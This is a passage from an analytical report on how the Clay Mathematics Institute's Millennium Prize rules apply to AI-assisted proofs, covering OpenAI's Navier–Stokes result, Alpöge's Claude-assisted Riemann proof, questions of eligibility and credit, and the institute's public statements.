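The rumor may still have helped OpenAI, because it suggested that major problems were now within reach. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumor can now set off a massive AI effort on somebody else's problem. Tao feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions as a result. Section 8(b) gives them a small incentive to keep sharing, since it can reward them only for ideas they have published.

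### Authorship and the debate among mathematicians

The European Mathematical Society celebrated the result in its statement of 10 September but wrote that mathematicians would need to resolve questions of authorship and credit for work that people and machines do together. Its other main concern was that OpenAI had used an internal model that other researchers could not access.

In an anonymous letter of the same date, *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), "a worried Belgian researcher" objected more sharply that the paper lists only OpenAI as its author. Readers therefore cannot tell where the strategy came from, what the company's researchers contributed or exactly what the agents did.

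This objection is directly relevant to section 8(c). To decide on attribution, the institute would want to know which ideas came from earlier papers, from OpenAI's staff and from the agents. OpenAI has described its process in general terms, but a list of contributors and a record of where the main ideas first appeared would be much more useful.

*AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter on 11 September criticizing AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of mathematical understanding.

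### New results since September

On 20 November, Tao reported that Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu had written a human-readable proof, with a Lean version, that the Euler equations can break down even without a force. The new paper does not give them priority on that question, because OpenAI had already announced a proof in September.

Their announced proof of unforced breakdown for Navier–Stokes matters more for the prize. If it is complete, they will be solvers without relying on section 8(b), and the institute will have two solutions to consider. Section 8(a) allows the institute to divide a prize among multiple solvers, but the rules do not specify how to choose between separate solutions or whether the earlier one takes precedence.

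An award for the November proof would probably weaken the case for crediting Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. The proof relies on a self-similar flow instead of an external force, and Laín-Sanclemente treats self-similar flows as the main alternative to layer cascades.

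## Who could be paid, and OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize

The 2018 rules allow the institute to pay a "person" and do not mention AI. An AI system is almost certainly ineligible. OpenAI might qualify, because the law often counts companies as persons. The employees who directed the agents might also qualify. OpenAI has announced it does not intend to claim the prize, but the rules contain no procedure for claiming one. The institute could still offer OpenAI the money, or award it to other people for a later proof.

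### The wording of sections 8(a) and 8(d)

Section 8(a) of the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules lets the institute award no prize, award the prize "to one person", or divide it among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs". Under section 8(d), any person may be eligible except a disqualified person under section 4946 of the US tax code or a serving member of the institute's scientific advisory board or board of directors.

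Section 4946 lists the people and organizations with close ties to a private foundation. These are mainly its large donors, its managers, their close relatives, and businesses or trusts in which these insiders hold more than 35 percent. The list helps stop insiders from using a foundation's tax-exempt money for their own benefit. Landon Clay's children and grandchildren, for example, could not win a Millennium Prize.

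Nothing public suggests that OpenAI or any of the mathematicians involved with Navier–Stokes is a disqualified person. OpenAI could become one by making a large enough donation to the institute.

The rules do not define "person" or "solver". The table separates their wording from what a reader can infer from it.

| Text of the 2018 rules | Inference |
|---|---|
| The institute may award the prize "to one person" (section 8(a)) | A company could qualify if "person" has its usual legal meaning |
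| The institute may divide the prize among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs" (section 8(a)) | The drafters were thinking of human beings, since companies have no heirs |
| "Any person" may be eligible, apart from disqualified persons and serving board members (section 8(d)) | "Person" may include companies, because the tax code defines the word that way |
| Anyone seeking a prize accepts the jurisdiction of certain courts "for itself and its property" (closing paragraph) | "Itself" suits a company, but this is a standard legal phrase and carries little weight |
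| The rules do not mention AI | The drafters probably did not consider whether an AI system could solve one of the problems |

### Whether an AI system could receive the prize

American law does not recognize software as a person. A program cannot own money or answer a lawsuit in the New Hampshire courts named in the rules for disputes. This is an inference from general law, but it leaves little doubt about how section 8(d) applies to software. Even if the institute removed the word "person" from its rules, it would still have to pay somebody, most likely the company that owns the system.

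The institute could name the system in the prize citation, because no rule limits what a citation may contain. It would first have to decide which system to name, since OpenAI used more than one version of its internal model, as well as Codex and GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether OpenAI could receive it

The tax code's general definition of "person" includes companies, partnerships and trusts as well as individuals. Section 8(d) takes only the term "disqualified person" from the code, so the general definition may not apply. But section 4946, which defines that term, includes businesses controlled by a foundation's insiders. Excluding them would be unnecessary if no business could win the prize, which suggests that businesses can. This is weak evidence at best, since the drafters probably cited section 4946 as a whole without considering each entry.

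The word "heirs" is weak evidence that OpenAI was not eligible for the prize. It lets the institute pay the family of a solver who has died, but it does not require every solver to be a person.

OpenAI has more difficulty with the word "solvers". A company acts through its employees and machines, and owning the system that found a proof connects it only indirectly to the solution. If a professor proved a theorem on a university's computers, the university would not expect to receive the prize. OpenAI could reply that section 8(a) uses "person" rather than "solver" for an award to a single recipient, and that the paper names no other author.

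The text therefore permits an award to a company but does not clearly provide for one. The institute would have to settle the question, and its decisions are final under section 3(c).

### The staff and the earlier authors

OpenAI's employees are persons, so their eligibility depends on whether they solved the problem. By OpenAI's account, the employees chose which problems to try, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and passed ideas between groups.

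Accounts of how much this contributed to the proof differ:

- Quanta Magazine wrote that the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and credited those mathematicians with the result.
- Metz, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, a New York Times article, reported that the researchers had passed "key ideas" between teams of agents.
- OpenAI wrote that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, which suggests that the staff relayed ideas and did not supply them.
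- Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Alpöge the proof had needed "very little human input". He disputes this, but he also says that OpenAI's staff had used Codex to write the prompt they showed him.

On this evidence, the staff resemble a research supervisor who chooses a problem, assigns it to several students and passes notes among them. Mathematicians would normally credit the students with such a proof. The staff would have had an even weaker claim to the prize before 2018, when the rules still called for a "major personal contribution". The current rules do not define how much a solver must contribute, so the institute could decide that this kind of direction is enough.

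The institute would then have to find out which staff directed the agents, because the announcement does not name them. The rules set no limit on how many solvers may share a prize. If the institute divided the money equally among twenty people, each would receive $50,000. Their employment contracts might determine whether they could keep the money.

Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng are also persons under any reading of section 8(d). Fefferman told Quanta that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story, but the institute could include them only by applying section 8(b), which covers solutions that depend crucially on earlier insights.

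### OpenAI's statement and its reason

In its announcement of 8 September, OpenAI wrote, "We do not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for this result." In the preceding sentence, it said its goal in releasing the result was to report on the "substantial progress" of its AI models. OpenAI did not explain why this goal was a reason not to claim the money. Daily Baltic summarized the reason as wanting recognition for the models' success.

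The Next Web took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as the "clearest available signal" that the company itself doubted whether the proof met the formal criteria, especially because the proof uses an external force. It argued that a company that had unambiguously solved the problem would claim the prize and enjoy doing so.

This is a poor inference, because in the same announcement OpenAI wrote without qualification that its proof resolves the prize problem, whose official wording allows a force. The Next Web also misread a passage it cited as support, attributing the unforced Euler result to Alpöge and Buckmaster when OpenAI was describing the work of its own agents.

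Other motives are at least as plausible. The prize money is small for OpenAI, and claiming it would have drawn attention to whether a company can win. A claim would also have worsened the dispute over credit on the day the dispute began. OpenAI has not given any of these as a reason.

### What it means not to claim

The rules have no claim form or application deadline. The institute accepts no submissions and chooses which solutions to consider, so OpenAI's statement that it will not claim the prize has no procedural effect.

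The rules mention applying only in their closing paragraph, under which "any person applying for or seeking award of a Prize" accepts the jurisdiction of the courts in New Hampshire. A solver who never seeks the prize has arguably not agreed to this, but that doesn't affect whether the institute can offer an award.

The institute could still offer OpenAI the prize once the other conditions are met. It awarded the prize to Perelman before he refused it, so it does not need a solver's agreement in advance. OpenAI could also change its mind, because it has only said what it intends to do.

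The institute could instead take OpenAI's statement as a reason to make no award. Section 8(c) allows this if the institute cannot decide on "the appropriateness of an award", which might be in doubt when a recipient has publicly declined to seek the money. The rules do not cover what happens to a prize that the winner refuses.

### Whether the statement binds anyone else

OpenAI's statement probably does not legally bind even OpenAI, since the company announced an intention and made no promise to anyone. It is less clear whether the statement covers OpenAI's staff. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI says that "we" means "the researchers and the agents". If it means the same in the sentence about the prize, the researchers have also said that they do not intend to claim it. Each of them could still accept an offer, unless an employment contract prevented it.

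OpenAI's statement does not bind people outside the company. Córdoba and his colleagues could accept a share under section 8(b), and Buckmaster and Alpöge could accept a prize for their own proof.

### The effect on publication

Because OpenAI is not claiming the prize, it has one less reason to send its proof to a journal, but referees would still examine the written argument, and publication would give the paper a permanent place in the literature.

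OpenAI could keep others from receiving a prize that it does not want itself by leaving the paper on its website. Section 4(a) requires the solution to appear in a Qualifying Outlet no matter who receives the money. If the proof never does, the institute cannot use it as the basis for an award to OpenAI's staff or to researchers who did earlier work, unless the institute makes an exception or counts another mathematician's published account.

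### Whether a later proof could win

The 2018 rules do not require a winning proof to be the first, although Metz wrote that the institute had offered $1 million for the "first correct solution" to each problem. Section 2 allocates $1 million to each problem, so there is only one prize for Navier–Stokes, but a later proof by other people could win it if the institute had not already paid someone else.

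If the institute turned down OpenAI's proof, the rule it used could affect whether a later solver could win the prize. Under section 7(a), it can decide to award no prize "for the Proposed Solution", which would leave the problem open to other solvers. Under section 8(c), it can decide to award none "for a particular Problem", wording that seems to close the whole problem, at least for a time. A dispute over who deserves credit for OpenAI's proof falls under section 8(c), so in principle it could keep a later solver from winning the prize.

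Buckmaster and Alpöge are the most likely to be paid because their proof of unforced breakdown has named human authors. They had still not released the key computer calculation, according to a Taiwanese news report of 29 November, *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026). The proof would also need its own qualifying publication and two-year wait.

Lei and Ren's simplified proof establishes the same kind of forced breakdown as OpenAI's, and the rules do not require a solution to be the first or to be independent of earlier ones. Because it uses two of OpenAI's ideas, the institute could recommend under section 8(b) that OpenAI share the award for its prior work. If OpenAI refused its share, Lei and Ren could in theory receive the full $1 million for simplifying OpenAI's proof. The institute would probably consider such an award inappropriate, and it has the discretion to refuse it.

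### The prize beside the computing cost

The search cost OpenAI more than the prize would pay. Bubeck's estimate of several million dollars is the more direct of the two published, since he works for the company. A commentary in Daily Baltic put the cost at $10 million or more, at least ten times the prize, but gave no source.

The Navier–Stokes agents used 130 billion output tokens, which works out to about $7.70 per million tokens if the total cost was $1 million and about $77 if it was $10 million. If the $10 million also covers OpenAI's attempts on the other problems, which brought the total to about 300 billion tokens, the cost falls to about $33 per million. Neither published estimate mentions salaries or the cost of training the model.

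The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told Metz that this was a "very expensive process" but that the cost of running AI systems tends to fall as companies make them more efficient. If the cost fell to a tenth of Daily Baltic's figure, the prize would roughly pay for a similar search. For now, the prize money gives AI companies little incentive to attempt the problems.

In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute described one purpose of the prizes as recognizing achievements "of historic magnitude". A solver's computing bill has no bearing on that, and the institute did not set up the prizes to reimburse research.

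### The criticism of OpenAI's conduct

Some of the criticism was about OpenAI racing for the result and then declining the prize. On the day of the announcement, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted OpenAI's sentence about the prize with evident disbelief. The user compared the case to an informal rule among mathematicians that senior researchers do not sweep in and solve a problem they know a colleague's PhD student is working on. In this case, the user wrote, a "multibillion dollar company" had heard that somebody might have solved a problem, put all its efforts into it, and then said it did not want the prize.

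Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised a concern about what happens when a company that supplies scientists with research tools can also use far greater resources to compete with them. Its reporter found it striking that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars after hearing that outside researchers, one of them an employee of a rival, were close to a breakthrough.

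OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on X that the effort began after rumors that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. He wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." He added that the two approaches appeared to differ, although Scientific American described the methods for forced breakdown as similar.

The objection to racing applies even when the approaches differ, and Altman's remark about curiosity largely confirms that OpenAI was competing. In the company's defense, it tried all six open problems and did not start by singling out one it knew Buckmaster and Alpöge were working on. But it continued the search after Buckmaster's message of 3 September.

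OpenAI does not appear to have responded to the complaint about the prize itself. That complaint is weaker, because declining the money leaves it available to other mathematicians. If OpenAI had claimed it, the company would have been competing directly with them for the award as well.

Buckmaster says OpenAI staff told him on 6 September that if the company published after he and Alpöge did, it would say that the two of them deserved the prize and were the "closest humans to the problem". OpenAI did publish after them, but it did not suggest in its announcement that anyone else should receive the prize.

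## How the institute has responded to solutions found by AI

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay a prize for a solution that AI found. It published statements on 11 September and 4 December 2026, and in early December its president, Martin Bridson, discussed the question with the BBC and the mathematics podcast Numberphile. The institute defends the principles behind its rules and wants people to understand a proof before it makes an award. It has had two cases to consider since 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

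### The statement of 11 September

Three days after OpenAI released its proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem "has apparently been settled". It shared in the excitement and hoped for "waves of new human understanding" as people analyzed the ideas behind the work. On the prize, it referred readers to its 2018 rules for evaluating a result and assigning credit. It called this process "deliberately unhurried" and promised updates.

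The word "apparently" probably reflects the prize rules more than doubt about the mathematics. Section 7(a) forbids anyone affiliated with the institute from recognizing the status of a solution on request, and saying outright that the problem was solved could have looked like official recognition.

The institute did not name OpenAI or mention AI in its statement, although AI agents had found the proof. It referred only to "new technologies" that speed up mathematical research and had raised hopes of a solution. It gave at least as much weight to earlier breakthroughs in the field, some of which had won its Clay Research Award.

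Most of the statement explains why the institute offers the prizes. It gives three purposes:

1. to show the public that the frontier of mathematics is open and close at hand, with many important problems still unsolved;
2. to emphasize the lasting value of working on the deepest and most difficult problems;
3. to recognize mathematical achievements of historic magnitude.

The institute added that the problems are not like "fiendish crosswords", which are finished once somebody has filled them in. It expects work on a Millennium problem to produce new methods that are useful far beyond that problem, so a correct answer is only part of what it hoped to get from the prize.

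### Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. One way to state it uses π(x), the number of primes up to x, and li(x), a standard estimate of that number. The hypothesis is equivalent to the bound

|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

for some constant C and every x from 2 upward. Up to one million, for example, there are 78,498 primes, and the estimate is too high by about 130. The hypothesis guarantees that the error stays small in this sense however far one counts.

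Alpöge announced his result in a short statement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (quoted in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). He released the proof as Lean code and had not yet shared a written paper. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that he used an unreleased version of Claude and that the proof is 17 million lines, or 250,000 pages, long. That is 68 lines a page, so the page count probably describes a printout of the code.

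*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the next day, the organizations responsible for Lean had announced that the proof passed their computer checks. Other mathematicians ran the code independently, using several checking programs in case one had a bug, and confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly. The same code proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement that the prize does not require.

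It is less clear how much of the argument is Alpöge's own. According to IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, he wrote that he had steered the work toward the right framework and that Claude then performed brilliantly in the final stage. His description does not establish whether choosing the framework was a decisive contribution or a modest one. That depends on how many other frameworks looked plausible and how much Claude had suggested.

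### How the two proofs compare

| | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Alpöge's Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 8 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Named human solver | None; OpenAI is the only listed author | Levent Alpöge, working with Claude |
| Readable paper | 166 pages, released with the code | None at the time of the announcement |
| Size of the Lean proof | About 230,000 or 616,000 lines, depending on the source | About 17 million lines |
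| Outside checks of the code | One named re-run, reported nine days later | Lean's organizations and others, by the next day |
| Wish for the prize | OpenAI does not intend to claim it | Alpöge has not said |

The rules on who can be paid are easier to apply to the Riemann proof because a person, Alpöge, put his name to the result and can explain what he did. The institute would still have to decide whether he counts as the solver, but it would not have to identify the staff members who directed the agents or decide whether a company can win.

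The Navier–Stokes proof is further along than the Riemann proof in being published and understood. OpenAI released a paper that specialists could read, and within three months Lei and Ren had rebuilt and simplified the argument. The Riemann code is between 28 and 74 times as long as OpenAI's, depending on which count of OpenAI's lines is right. Reading all 250,000 pages within the two-year wait would require more than 340 pages a day. Mathematicians will therefore have to extract the main ideas and write a much shorter proof, perhaps with AI's help.

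A journal would need such a paper before it could referee the result in the usual way. The institute could instead accept the code release under its exception for unusual outlets. The earliest it could then award the prize would be 20 November 2028, about ten weeks after the earliest date for Navier–Stokes.

The Riemann proof may gain general acceptance before mathematicians understand it. Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis. All of these now hold without the assumption, so number theorists have a strong reason to rely on the new theorem even if they cannot yet follow its proof. No comparable body of work depends on OpenAI's theorem, so fewer mathematicians need to take a position on it.

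On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear Jack Thorne talk about the Riemann proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The rules let the institute count professional gatherings as evidence of acceptance, but a full room after eleven days shows interest in the proof more than agreement that it is correct.

Alpöge could also win the Navier–Stokes prize, because he and Buckmaster announced their proof of unforced breakdown on the same day. The rules do not bar one person from winning two prizes.

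### What Bridson told the BBC and Numberphile

Bridson spoke to the BBC about the Riemann prize. According to Forshaw's account of the BBC report, he said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and added, "The conversations are ongoing. We haven't decided." His remarks had appeared by 2 December, when the Israeli newspaper Globes quoted them.

On the same day, the Clay Mathematics Institute posted a link to Bridson's Numberphile interview with Brady Haran, titled "What next for the Millennium Prizes?". According to a Chinese summary by IT之家, Bridson said the institute was still discussing who deserves credit for the Riemann proof. He said it would not release the money until mathematicians had drawn enough knowledge that people can understand from the proof. He thought credit mattered more than the prize, because mathematicians care more about the beauty of the subject and fair recognition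 than about money.

His uncertainty about credit applies more to Navier–Stokes, where the paper names no person at all, than to a case where a named mathematician worked with one company's model. His remark about money also helps explain why OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize does not make the institute's task much easier. The institute would still have to name somebody in the citation or have a reason for naming nobody.

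Bridson's condition about understanding is stricter than the written rules, which require only general acceptance. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof based on the Lean check alone, but that would not meet his condition.

### The statement of 4 December

Two days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute published a longer position. It called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and expected the path from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The word "required" suggests that the institute, like Bridson, treats understanding as part of general acceptance. The phrase "human understanding" occurs twice in the September statement and four times in the December one.

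The institute acknowledged that it had devised its rules when computers played a smaller part in mathematics and formal verification was far less developed. It still considered the underlying principles valid, that a solution should be correct and that its acceptance should come from understanding.

The institute adopted its current rules in 2018, four years after the Flyspeck project had finished, so it could have mentioned computer-checked proofs but did not. At the time, an AI system that could both find a proof and formalize it within a week was not a realistic prospect.

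The institute commented briefly on Navier–Stokes, saying it was a pleasure to follow how understanding of the work was developing. It referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled, but described the Riemann proof as "found and formally verified". A computer has checked both proofs, so the wording does not reflect a difference in the mathematics. The institute may have been repeating the caution of its September statement (dated the 11th, though the institute gave the date as the 10th). The plural "claims" could also include Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of unforced breakdown, which depended on unpublished data when they announced it.

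This time the institute mentioned artificial intelligence and wrote that its principles "remain undimmed" in a new era of mathematics. It said that Alpöge had announced the Riemann proof but did not say who had found it. It did not mention Anthropic, Claude or OpenAI. This wording leaves open who should get credit in both cases.

The institute gave the same purposes for the prizes in both statements, but a small change elsewhere suggests that it recognizes how much has happened. In September, it wrote that the problems "provide foci" for a struggle across generations, which it changed in December to "were intended to provide foci". Alpöge made a similar point about his own result, describing "a loss of a principal guiding light", though he expected something greater to follow across science.

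In its December statement, the institute gave no timetable and did not say whether it would amend its rules or whether an AI system's part in a proof reduces anyone's claim to the prize money.

### The institute's powers under section 3

Under section 3(a) of the 2018 rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute has the sole authority to award prizes and may interpret or modify the rules as it sees fit. The rules do not require it to consult mathematicians or give notice before changing them, and they do not protect people who have already published a solution. The institute could therefore adopt a rule about AI in 2027 and apply it to both proofs.

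Under Section 3(b), the institute may take advice from its scientific advisory board and others, but it does not have to follow that advice. It could therefore include any number of experts in the conversations that Bridson mentioned without being bound by their views.

Under section 3(c), decisions on "whether, when, to whom and under what conditions" to award a prize are final. The words "under what conditions" might allow the institute to attach terms to an award. It could, for example, ask OpenAI to release its agents' messages so that historians could trace where the main ideas came from. The rules do not specify which conditions are acceptable, and a solver who disliked the institute's terms could decline the prize.

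Under section 3(d), the institute's deliberations stay private for fifty years unless both of its boards agree to release them. Notes of a meeting held in December 2026 could therefore stay closed until December 2076, after which the rule would allow their release but not require it.

Confidentiality lets experts judge a colleague's work frankly. It also makes it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to put pressure on advisers, since neither company knows their opinions. This matters more than usual because many mathematicians now use both companies' products or work with them.

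Confidentiality also has a drawback in the first cases about AI. Under the rules, people whose solutions the institute evaluates have no right to an explanation and "shall not receive" one. If the institute refused a prize, other mathematicians might never learn whether it objected to the use of AI, could not settle the credit, or had some other reason. They would then have little idea how to document their own work with AI. The institute could avoid this by amending section 3(d) or by publishing a general policy without discussing individual cases.

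A dissatisfied solver would have little chance in court. The rules allow for the possibility of lawsuits and are governed by Delaware law, but they also give the institute sole discretion and make its decisions final.

### Keeping the present rules

The institute's statement of 4 December comes closest to defending the current rules, although it endorses their principles rather than every clause. Keeping the rules would be fair to people who released solutions under them. It would also serve the purpose of recognizing historic achievements, because the long wait gives mathematicians time to learn what a proof contributes before the institute decides whom to honor.

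The best argument against this course is that the present rules do not define how much a person must contribute to count as a solver, so the institute would have to decide that in private, case by case. If it could not agree, section 8(c) would let it withhold the prize because of uncertain attribution. Two of the most important results since 2000 could then go unrecognized, and nobody outside the institute would know why.

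### Adding a rule on AI

Bridson's remark that the rules predate AI is an argument for updating them, though Forshaw does not quote him calling for an amendment. The institute could amend the rules to require a minimum human contribution, exclude solutions that AI found largely on its own, or ask solvers to disclose how they used AI.

Any minimum requirement for human contribution would be hard to apply. Awan (2026) asks what counts as an AI discovery in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, and the two cases show why the question has no simple answer. Alpöge says he steered Claude toward a framework, while OpenAI's researchers moved ideas between groups of agents. The companies hold the detailed records of this work, and each has an interest in how outsiders describe its model's role. The institute used to have such a test, the "major personal contribution", but removed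 it in 2018.

Requiring a minimum human contribution could also discourage honesty, because solvers would have a reason to play down what their AI system did in order to win the $1 million. A disclosure rule would be easier to apply and fit what leading journals already ask of authors. It would give the institute better evidence about credit but would not determine who should receive the money.

Everyone also now knows which two proofs a new rule would affect first, so by writing one the institute would in effect be deciding those cases. It could apply the rule only to later solutions, but it would still have to judge OpenAI and Alpöge under the old wording.

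### Rewarding the people who explain a proof

Yates argues that if AI can generate huge numbers of proofs, producing mathematics may no longer be the main bottleneck. If so, a prize could do more good by rewarding people who turn a correct proof into one that others can use. Bridson's condition strengthens the case for this, because it makes any award depend on the work of those people. Reducing the Riemann proof's 250,000 pages to a readable argument could take more human effort than finding the proof did.

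This idea suits the institute's aim to emphasize the value of work on the hardest problems. It fits less well with the aim to recognize historic achievements, since explaining a theorem differs from proving it. The institute made that distinction with the Poincaré conjecture, when it offered the prize to Perelman and not to the teams who had worked out the details of his preprints.

The 2018 rules would be another obstacle, because they provide for solvers and for people who contributed earlier insights, but not for people who explain a proof afterward. To pay them, the institute would have to change the rules or treat their explanation as a solution in its own right. Choosing among them could also be difficult, because a long proof may have dozens of expositors, each responsible for a different part.

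The institute's website lists a Dissemination Award, which is separate from the Millennium Prizes. Giving that award to expositors such as Lei and Ren would be a simpler way to honor them, and the institute could keep the $1 million for whoever it decides solved the problem.

### Withdrawing or redirecting the money

The institute could use its power to modify the rules to end the prizes. This would free the $4 million in prizes for the four problems it still labels unsolved. Bridson's view that money does not drive mathematicians gives the idea some support, as does OpenAI's having spent more on its search than the prize would pay.

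But the institute offered the prizes more to tell the public that mathematics still has deep unsolved problems than to pay people for solving them, and a standing offer of $1 million does that well. Withdrawing the offer just as AI has settled two of the seven could make people think that no deep problems remain. For Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, it would also look like breaking a promise, because the solvers announced their results while the offer stood.

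Redirecting the money is a milder option. In September, someone on Mastodon suggested that the Navier–Stokes prize could go to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for their earlier work. The institute could also use the money to support young mathematicians, as it did with the prize money Perelman refused. That would fit OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize and would help people whose careers AI may make less secure.

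A fund for young mathematicians would not by itself credit anyone with solving the problem. This did not matter in Perelman's case because the institute had already named him the winner. It could also name OpenAI the winner before setting up a fund, if it decides that a company can win.
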